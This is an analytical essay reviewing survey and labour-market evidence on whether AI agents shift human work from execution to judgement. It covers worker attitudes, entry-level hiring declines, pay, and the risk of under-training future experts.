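The usual promise is that agents will take the tedious tasks and leave people the interesting ones. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tasks most exposed to AI are the tedious ones. The researchers had 202 workers rate 171 tasks they knew well on 33 questions about meaningful work, including how much freedom the task allowed, whether it made them happy, and whether they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy. They then had GPT-4o play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks in the same way.

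Ranjit and colleagues used an index built from AI patents to measure exposure to AI, and compared 3,179 computer tasks that were likely to be exposed with 2,349 that were not. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, and lower on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. The exposed tasks included an art director's first page layouts, and the less exposed ones included counselling students.

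Two of the questions that showed no clear difference are just as relevant. Exposed tasks didn't look more bureaucratic or pointless, as they should have if AI mostly took the drudgery. Less exposed tasks didn't score higher on needing moral reasoning, accountability or subjective judgement, which they should have if judgement protected tasks from AI.

The differences Ranjit and colleagues found are small. They counted a difference as meaningful from 0.1 points on a five-point scale, though differences within a single sector were often larger. GPT-4o's ratings were typically about 1.1 points away from a human's, only slightly more than the humans differed from each other. Random errors average out over thousands of tasks, but a systematic bias, such as rating creative work high on happiness by default, would not. When they used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences held up.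 The exception was creativity, so the finding about happiness and freedom is firmer.

Patents also show what companies hoped to build, which may differ from what people use agents for. But the records of Perplexity's agent are consistent with the patents, since users asked it to create something in half of their requests.

Exposure to automation doesn't necessarily mean that a worker loses a task. The art director may enjoy choosing among twenty layouts more than drawing the first one, or may miss the drawing. Ranjit and colleagues worry that people will miss the work, an outcome they call "mass demoralization", and point out that managers and vendors usually decide which tasks to automate. None of their participants had gone through such a change, so the survey can show which tasks people would miss but not whether they have become unhappier.

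They also asked 197 people who work in software and similar technical jobs how an AI system for these tasks should behave. These developers preferred stricter systems than the workers did, and the gaps were widest in community and social services, education and management. Stricter systems leave workers less room for judgement. For example, a teacher whose software enforces coursework deadlines cannot decide to accept late work for a good reason.

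### Developers and the work they identify with

Software developers have used agents longest, and researchers have studied their attitudes most closely. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) analysed 860 valid replies to a survey sent to 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025. Developers rated each kind of task on its value, how well it fitted their professional identity, how far others would hold them responsible for it, and how demanding it was. They also rated how open they were to AI support for each kind of task and how often they used it.

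Developers were more open to AI, and used it more, on tasks that were valuable, demanding or likely to bring blame if they went wrong. On tasks close to their identity they were less open to AI, but used it more. The effects were modest. When a task fitted a developer's identity one standard deviation better, openness was 0.09 standard deviations lower and use was 0.15 higher. Almost all developers (97%) identified with coding, compared with 31% for writing documentation. They wanted to pass on work such as documentation and setting up software environments to AI, but mostly wanted to keep mentoring new colleagues themselves, because the relationship is the point of mentoring.

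People may use AI most for work they would rather keep because the tools were best at coding, or because people who care about a craft try out new tools for it. Some respondents wanted AI to write the repetitive code and leave them the fun parts, while one refused help with coding because that was the part they enjoyed. Those who cared about accountability had a practical reason to stay involved. One would not fully delegate a code review because "my approval puts my name on it".

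In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern "bounded delegation", in which developers want AI to do the work around their craft but not the craft itself. They also report that developers spend about a tenth of the working day writing code. If so, an agent that wrote all the code instantly, without instructions or checking, would free about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. Much of the execution that developers might hand over is in the rest of the day.

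By August 2026, agents had become much more capable, and a follow-up survey at Microsoft asked developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) sorted 331 answers. In 45%, developers described doing familiar work faster, and in 37%, doing work that had been out of reach. Only 12% described new work, such as directing agents or setting standards for them.

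The share of developers who direct agents may be higher than one in eight, because the question asked about new abilities, and someone who spends all day instructing agents may not think of that as one. The question was also optional, and only about 9% of the developers invited answered it. Still, the answers suggest that when developers themselves describe what AI has changed, they mention speed and scope far more often than a move to directing agents.

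Choudhuri and colleagues warn in the follow-up that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. This is their interpretation, drawn partly from other research, and the survey didn't measure how many developers are in this position.

### Social scientists with similar jobs and different habits

Use of agents can vary widely even within one kind of profession. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026, the starting point for its trial of Claude Code. About 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% said they used a coding agent more than once a week. The question covered only agents that run from the command line, where users type instructions in a text window, so it missed people who used desktop versions.

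Among economists, 39% used these agents, compared with 25% of political scientists and 4% to 6% of researchers in education, communication and public health. One likely reason is that economists spend more time on the sort of data analysis that agents do well. Researchers with typically male names also used agents at over twice the rate of those with typically female names, and the gap remained between people in the same field at the same career stage.

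Anthropic also asked the researchers to rate from 1 to 10 whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers and whether it will make the social sciences better. About 70% gave productivity the higher rating. The researchers had volunteered for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, yet many still expected it to help individual careers more than the field.

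### Executives, managers and staff

Gallup, an American polling company that also advises employers, has the best evidence on rank because it recruits its panel by random sampling. Its *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors used AI at work at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17%, 15% and 9% in 2023. The gap between leaders and individual contributors grew from 8 points to 25, but leaders were about twice as likely to use AI this often in both years. Leaders were also more likely to call the effect on their productivity extremely positive (21% compared with 13%).

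Part of the gap comes from who has the tools. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026. In organisations that make AI available, 67% of leaders were frequent users, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors. Most of the difference is between leaders and everyone else.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. An executive can therefore be keen on AI without having spent much time checking an agent's work.

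The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. For a company of 1,000 people, executives expected seven fewer jobs and employees expected five more. Workers were the more pessimistic group in the 2026 surveys of over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reports that workers were still substantially worried about job security, although most employers did not expect to cut staff because of AI in the near future. Both results can be true, because employees can expect their company to grow and still worry that their own job will go. The difference between them is a reason not to describe staff in general as more or less fearful than their bosses.

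#### What consultancies find

Consultancies ask more detailed questions, but they also sell advice on adopting AI. The consulting firm BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 people in 14 markets, with roughly equal numbers of leaders, managers and "frontline" employees, by which it means office workers who manage nobody. All but the first row of this table covers only people who use AI regularly:

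| | Leaders | Managers | Frontline employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least several times a week | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Say they save eight hours a week or more | 60% | 52% | 42% |
| Don't put the saved time into more strategic work | 36% | 43% | 58% |
| Enjoy their work more since adopting AI | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| Feel more mental strain | 48% | 37% | 37% |

The survey results are a problem for the strong claim that agents shift human work from execution to judgement. In the Stanford survey, the most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for high-value work, but in BCG's survey, most frontline employees who already use AI say the time they save doesn't go to such work. Leaders report both the most enjoyment and the most strain, so positive and negative attitudes aren't two ends of one scale.

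When BCG also asked all its respondents how AI had changed their work, 52% agreed that they spend more time reviewing and correcting AI output, and 47% agreed that their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI. Fewer (41%) agreed that they make more decisions, and 35% disagreed. These answers fit the weak claim better than the strong one. Two-thirds of respondents were leaders or managers, and BCG does not break these answers down by rank, so frontline employees may have answered differently.

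Most other surveys of enthusiasm also show a gap between roles. Jason Dorsey, a consultant who advises companies on AI adoption, found in his *National Study on Leading The Human Side of AI Adoption* that 80% of executives, 68% of managers and 46% of employees were enthusiastic. But daily use of AI differed little when the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 3,000 executives and 3,000 employees at large organisations in July and August 2026. 41% of the executives and 43% of the employees used it every day.

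The choice of sample seems to matter a lot. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* puts daily use among all American employees at 16% in August 2026, compared with 43% in Accenture's survey at almost the same time. Accenture covered 21 countries and only organisations with revenue above $300 million. This gap is larger than the one between leaders and individual contributors in most of these surveys.

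#### Trust in agents

Few surveys ask about agents separately from AI in general, and they ask people of different ranks different questions. In Accenture's survey, 53% of employees would trust an agent to complete tasks from start to finish. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries trusted agentic AI, and about three-quarters trusted generative AI more broadly. The software company SAS, which sells AI products, commissioned that survey. These results don't establish that bosses trust agents more than staff do, because trusting a technology is a much weaker commitment than letting it finish a job unsupervised.

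Familiarity with AI agents also differs by rank. In BCG's survey, 94% of leaders and 72% of frontline employees had heard of them. Only a limited understanding of what agents are was reported by 39% of leaders, compared with about six in ten managers and frontline employees. Some frontline employees therefore gave opinions on agents with little understanding of them.

### Experience

Experienced workers use AI less in some occupations, but they aren't clearly more opposed to it. In the 2025 Microsoft survey, more experienced developers used AI somewhat less than juniors but were about as open to it. Among the social scientists, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used coding agents weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Anthropic suggests that junior researchers work more directly with code and data and are under more pressure to publish.

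The pattern can reverse when people are asked what they want. In the Stanford survey, workers with more than ten years' experience wanted automation more than those with one or two years did, by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Perhaps experienced workers have had longer to get bored with the tedious tasks, or feel safer in their jobs.

Younger workers worry about their jobs but aren't hostile to AI. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* covers 2,900 full-time workers in Britain in 2026. Compare the Cloud's *UK workers report AI change fatigue for second straight year* reports that 44% of Gen Z respondents feared AI could replace their role, compared with 36% of all workers, but 59% of Gen Z were comfortable with AI directing parts of their work, compared with 45% overall. In the United States, Pew Research Center asked adults in June 2026 whether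 AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Among those aged 18 to 29, 73% said fewer, up from 61% in 2024 and now level with those aged 30 to 64.

Age is only a rough measure of experience, and young workers don't always choose to use AI. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) cites a survey of 5,875 workers by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, in which 45% of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressure to use AI. A junior who uses an agent every day because her manager expects it would count as an enthusiastic adopter in most usage figures.

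### Why attitudes might differ by role

Professional identity is the explanation that researchers have tested most directly. In the Microsoft survey, developers were less open to AI on work they identified with, though identity didn't stop them from using it. The explanation also fits the artists in the Stanford survey. People whose craft is the execution lose something they value when an agent takes it over, even if they keep the decisions, whereas a finance director who never enjoyed matching ledger lines does not. No survey has tested whether identity explains the gap between executives and staff.

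People may also like delegation when they receive the gains from it. A manager whose team produces more may get a bonus, while the team may get a higher target or fewer colleagues. The link in the Stanford survey between worry about job loss and reluctance to automate is consistent with this. So is a June 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,533 American adults in the workforce, run for Groundwork Collaborative, an economic advocacy group, in which 10% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their jobs, compared with 5% of high earners. None of these surveys compared people in the same job whose employers share the gains differently, which would be a proper test.

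Managers may also take to agents because they already direct other people and are used to answering for work they haven't seen done. Their success rate with Claude Code is slightly higher than that of software workers, which gives this idea some support. But managers in Kemp's data used AI only a little more often than the people they manage, and leaders, who may be further from daily supervision, used it much more.

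More ordinary explanations account for part of the difference. Kemp points out that leaders mostly do desk work such as writing, planning and analysis, which suits AI tools. Support from a manager seems to matter more than rank. Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported using AI, 78% were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. This 34-point gap is larger than the 21-point gap between leaders and individual contributors, though managers may also give more support to teams that already use AI.

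### Why attitudes are weak evidence about jobs

Employers usually decide which tasks to automate, and the opinions of workers who have no say in that decision are a poor forecast of it. The start-ups in the Stanford comparison served tasks that workers wanted to keep about as often as tasks they wanted automated. Strong resistance could still slow adoption. In Kemp's data, 43% of people who didn't use the AI their employer provided were ethically opposed to it.

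Opinions also change quickly. In Accenture's surveys, the share of employees who felt secure in their jobs rose from 48% in January 2026 to 66% by the summer. Their jobs probably did not become that much safer in half a year. Surveys from 2025 also measured attitudes to weaker agents, and people who refused to hand over their coding then may have handed it over since.

The job site Indeed found that 47% of employees expected AI to lead to deskilling and 24% to upskilling, while senior leaders were almost evenly split, at 38% and 37%, according to the recruitment news site Onrec. Both groups were guessing, and their roles gave them reasons to guess differently. Employees would bear the loss of skill, and leaders had often approved the AI.

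People sometimes misjudge even their own working day. In the Society for Human Resource Management's survey, workers who use AI estimated that it saves them about six hours a week and that they spend about four hours correcting its output. If the six hours don't already allow for the corrections, the net saving is about two hours. The follow-up study at Microsoft cites an earlier trial in which developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Agents have improved since that trial, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own time.

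## Labour-market data: hiring, pay and entry-level jobs

Payroll records, job adverts and official statistics don't depend on workers' opinions of AI or on how accurately they estimate their own time. If AI is moving human work from execution to judgement, these sources should show steady or rising demand for experienced workers, since judgement takes time to acquire. Job adverts should ask for more decision-making, and pay should rise for the people who make decisions. Jobs that consist mostly of execution, often entry-level ones, should become scarcer.

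Fewer entry-level jobs alone would not support the strong claim. Without the other three changes, AI would have replaced some people without making anyone else's work more skilled.

### How researchers measure exposure

No country records how much AI each worker uses, so most researchers compare occupations. They rate each occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI can do or is already used for. Then they check whether the most exposed occupations have fared differently from the rest since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

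In the most widely used ratings, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic adjust these ratings for actual use. They count a task only if AI could speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. They give full weight to uses that automate the task and half weight to uses that help a person do it.

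Suppose people in an occupation spend 40% of their time entering data, 20% writing letters and 40% visiting clients. A language model could double the speed of the data entry and the letters, so the job's theoretical exposure is 60%. If users have Claude do all the data entry but only ask it to help with the letters, the observed exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

AI is often used for far fewer tasks than it could speed up. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

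Neither measure separates execution from judgement. Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorising drug refills, although deciding whether a patient should have more of a drug is a judgement. Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe anyone using Claude for this task. A high score means that AI could save time in an occupation, not that people in it mostly carry out other people's decisions.

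High exposure also predicts job losses poorly. Massenkoff and McCrory cite an earlier estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said ten years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but radiologists do more than read scans, and the United States now has too few of them, partly because its population is ageing.

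### Young workers on American payrolls

Much of the public argument began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and follows employment in each group by age.

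Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The 16% in the November 2025 version isn't directly comparable with the 19%. For the 16%, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a bad year for sales. The 19% is the simple gap between the two groups. That simple gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in under a year.

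The gap exists because employers are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs have not been leaving or losing them more often than other young workers. Anthropic's technical departments fit this pattern, with the junior share of new hires down by two-thirds.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so these changes hardly affect total employment. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. AI may have closed some entry points to office work, but it has not caused widespread job losses at these firms.

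#### Where AI automates and where it helps

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to estimate how much of the AI use in each occupation automates tasks and how much helps a person do them. The table gives the change in employment since November 2022 that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use (a typical difference between occupations):

| Age | More use that automates | More use that helps a person |
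|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The two declines among younger workers and the 2.4% gain among those in their forties are unlikely to be chance, and the 1.5% gain is borderline. The pattern roughly fits the strong claim, since there are fewer beginners where AI automates work and more workers with experience where it assists. But the gains are far smaller than the losses. In the main comparison, experienced workers in the most exposed occupations have only kept level with those in the least exposed. Demand for them is therefore stable, but it should be rising if judgement is becoming more valuable, as the strong claim holds.

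The paper also compares occupations by how much they rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this difference disappears after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after the same adjustment, which fits the idea that experience has become more valuable. However, the index of tacit knowledge includes mechanical skill as well as coaching and settling conflicts, so the result may reflect demand for mechanics as much as demand for judgement about an AI's work.

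*Is generative AI a job killer?*, from the American think tank Brookings, found that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI software came out in 2022. Experienced freelancers, who offered better work at higher prices, lost the most. One possible reason is that freelancers often sell finished work, such as a translation or a logo, to clients who have already decided what they need. When they do, a skilled freelancer's advantage is largely in execution.

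#### Pay

If judgement were becoming scarce, employers should be raising the pay of people who have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI at any age. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. The only sign of employers paying more for judgement is that starting pay rose modestly faster for older people newly hired into exposed jobs.

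Base pay excludes bonuses, shares and commission, which are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI, so the data could be missing some of the gains. Pay also adjusts slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining job needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. If it takes over the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay falls. The strong claim assumes that AI takes over the easy tasks. Flat pay could mean that both effects are happening and roughly cancel out.

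### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Denmark has better data on who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupations. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They compared changes in earnings and hours after ChatGPT's release between workers who used AI chatbots and similar workers who didn't.

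Humlum and Vestergaard estimated average effects close to zero on both earnings and hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large gains in productivity.

The work itself had changed more. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where their employer did not promote it, and about 17% where their employer did. These tasks included writing prompts and drafts, checking the quality of AI output and writing rules for its use. Of the users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks in their job. This is some of the best evidence for the weak claim outside the technology industry, though five in six users reported no new tasks even where their employer promoted AI.

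Humlum and Vestergaard also found the American pattern of fewer young workers in exposed occupations. But employment of young workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were the cause, one would expect it to fall faster at the workplaces using AI.

By contrast, an American study described in Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with other firms, while their senior employment hardly changed. The study used CVs and job adverts covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Humlum and Vestergaard identified adopters by asking workers, while the American researchers looked for firms whose adverts mentioned generative-AI skills. Firms that recruit AI specialists may be reorganising much more deeply than firms that just give staff a chatbot, or they may be technology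 companies that were cutting junior hiring anyway.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use. More recent figures from Norway also show little change. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector jobs up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed.

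### Unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment because it is the most direct sign of harm, since unemployed people want jobs and haven't found them. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. The gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a rise in this gap of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3% to 6%.

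In July, McCrory updated the analysis and again found no relative increase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, contrasts this with a May 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.2%.

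Unemployment figures can miss a hiring problem among young people, though. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, and a new graduate may never have had one. Others who aren't hired stay in a job they had hoped to leave, take a different kind of job or go back to university. So Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate of entry into the most exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference only just statistically significant.

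The newest official figures cover the summer of 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

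The official survey can miss fairly large changes among young workers in exposed occupations because each month's sample includes few people aged 22 to 25 in those jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the survey's respondents from month to month. It estimates that about 2.7% of young people without a job moved into one of the most exposed occupations each month, and that this rate has not changed relative to that of 30- to 49-year-olds. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of more than a quarter, which would be bigger than the gap in the payroll data. The payroll data include enough young workers but cover only one company's clients, whereas the survey represents the whole country.

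### Job adverts

Job adverts might show changes in what employers want before employment figures do. Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, separate occupations prone to automation, which consist largely of structured mental tasks, from those prone to augmentation, where people work together with AI. According to *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article about the study, the data cover nearly all American vacancies from 2019 to March 2025. After generative AI arrived, employers advertised fewer automation-prone jobs, with fewer required skills, and more augmentation-prone jobs, with more complex ones. Adverts fell most in finance and technology.

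This supports the strong claim for one group of occupations and contradicts it for another. The remaining vacancies in structured office jobs require less skill, whereas they should require more if AI had taken over the execution and left the judgement. The lower requirement fits the prediction by Demirer, Horton and colleagues that a firm might automate many steps and keep a less skilled person to check the result.

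Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant response to generative AI in either job adverts or layoffs in more exposed occupations. American workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. The result on adverts may be compatible with changes in demand for particular occupations, because an overall exposure score combines occupations where demand fell with occupations where it rose. If adverts fell by 10% in half of the exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the other half, a study of exposure alone would find no change.

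Job adverts have also become harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling. It could also partly explain the longer lists of skills, since an employer who drafts an advert with AI can add "strategic thinking" without extra effort.

### What else could explain the gap among young workers

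The 19% gap may have causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the dispute is mostly about how much of the gap would have opened without AI.

Interest rates are the most prominent alternative explanation, suggested by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who consider the AI diagnosis flawed. American rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms that borrow at higher rates tend to hire less. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are mostly not the ones exposed to AI. In the August revision, adjusting for this sensitivity left the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations at about 18%. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked. However, the reply's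 measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may underestimate how much the 2022 increases hurt software companies.

Over-hiring during the pandemic may explain some, but not all, of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs. These workers did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home. Their employment relative to the least exposed occupations rose by about 13 points and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. A simple correction should have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back at that level. The pattern also remains when technology firms or computing occupations are left out.

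AI explains the timing of the decline less well. Frank, Sabet and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that exposed occupations were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly agree. When they adjusted for changes at each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to factors other than AI.

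Agents are too new to explain most of the gap. Cursor released its agent in November 2024, and Codex use grew most in 2026, but the gap had already reached 15 of its present 19 points by July 2025. If AI caused those 15 points, it did so mostly through chat assistants and older software, or because employers stopped hiring when they expected AI to improve.

Education makes the biggest difference to the estimates. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the decline in the most exposed occupations, from 18% to 9%. Also adjusting for interest rates and working from home brings it to 8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 19% to a rise of 3%. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes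 part of AI's real effect. The data can't settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves little to compare.

Working from home may also affect junior hiring, because new staff are harder to train at a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in data from online CVs and job adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link with AI. Fairlie and Wu, however, found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

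The gap is also smaller in the American Community Survey, a larger official survey, where it was about 2% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13% in the payroll data. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21% and 23%, but in education, health and public administration, exposed occupations grew faster than the others in the survey. So the payroll figures may be about right for office-based industries but wrong for the economy as a whole.

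The strongest evidence for AI as a cause is that the losses are concentrated among young workers, in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in the states that use Claude most. Interest rates, schooling and remote work would not obviously produce all three patterns. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An estimate of a few per cent is about as defensible as one of 19%.

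### The training problem

A fall in junior hiring matters even to people who already have jobs, because today's juniors are supposed to become the people with judgement. *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI is productive today because experts who trained without it know what to ask and can tell when a confident answer is wrong. They learned this by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. If AI now does the work on which they practised, firms are using up a supply of expertise that nobody is renewing.

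A shortage of senior workers would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 100 beginners a year, who spend five years as juniors and 25 as seniors, giving it 500 juniors and 2,500 seniors. If firms cut their intake by a fifth, after five years they would have 400 juniors but still 2,500 seniors. The number of seniors would be only 4% lower after ten years, and the full 20% fall would take 30 years. By then, most of the people who decided to hire fewer juniors would have retired. The data for 2022 to 2026 therefore can't show whether a shortage is coming.

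Every firm wants trained seniors but would prefer that someone else train them, so no firm has much reason to solve this alone. Suppose that training a junior costs a firm $20,000 more than her work is worth, and that once trained she will bring in $100,000 more than her pay. If there is a 50% chance that a competitor hires her away, the firm can expect to get back $50,000, a gain of $30,000 after the cost of training. But her routine work used to cover part of that cost. If AI does that work for almost nothing, the net cost of training her might rise to $60,000, and the firm would then expect to lose $10,000.

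#### Learning by directing agents

People may learn judgement in other ways. A junior who directs agents could see more cases in a year than her predecessors saw in five, and could practise setting rules and assessing results from her first week. AI can also pass on what experienced colleagues know. In a study of 5,000 customer service agents, described in *Borrowed expertise*, AI suggestions made novices and low-skilled workers 34% more productive but made little difference to the most experienced. The Danish data offer some further support, since workers who adopted chatbots were more likely to move to a new occupation, often a better-paid one. The earnings of adopters who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, though ambitious people may be more likely both to try AI and to change jobs.

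However, people can become productive sooner without learning the work. Brookings' essay also describes an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on tasks it could do but lowered their performance by about 19 percentage points on a task it couldn't. The consultants followed a convincing wrong answer, and a junior is less likely to notice one. In the experiments with programmers and students, people who let AI do the work also understood it less well.

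The reply is stronger if AI acts as a tutor and makes learners work things out. The professor accepts that it can do this, but says that students mostly use AI to get answers, and that a company whose product withheld them would lose customers to one that didn't. This is one teacher's observation, and an employer can require practice more easily than a chatbot can get students to practise, because the employer decides what its juniors work on. A firm might have a junior do one reconciliation a month by hand and compare her result with the agent's.

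Experienced people may lose skill as well. Margondai and colleagues review a study of 19 doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. When working without it, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The patients in the two periods differed, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. If it does, the supply of expertise would shrink faster than through retirement alone.

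#### Proposals for training

Few detailed proposals exist so far. Brookings' essay calls the problem a coordination failure that industry associations, the bodies that award professional qualifications, and governments should solve. An accounting body could, for example, require trainees to complete a certain number of reconciliations without AI before they qualify. That would stop firms from undercutting each other on training, but it would also make trainees more expensive, so firms might hire even fewer.

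Governments could instead spread the cost of training across employers. Since 2017 Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy, which they can spend on training. A firm that doesn't train still pays, so it gains less by hiring people its competitors have trained. But a levy funds apprenticeships without determining what apprentices do, so someone who spent two years approving an agent's work without reading it would still count as an apprentice.

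The problem would also be smaller if firms turned out to need fewer senior workers. If AI learns to make most of these judgements, training people to make them would be partly wasted. A firm deciding whether to hire a 22-year-old has to guess what AI will be able to do when she is 35, and it can avoid the guess by hiring someone experienced.

### What labour-market data can't yet show

Payroll records contain a job title, an age and a salary, so an accountant who investigates a doubtful entry looks the same as one who approves forty entries without reading them. The records can show whether employers want more accountants, or older ones, but only studies that observe the work can show whether it has moved from execution to judgement.

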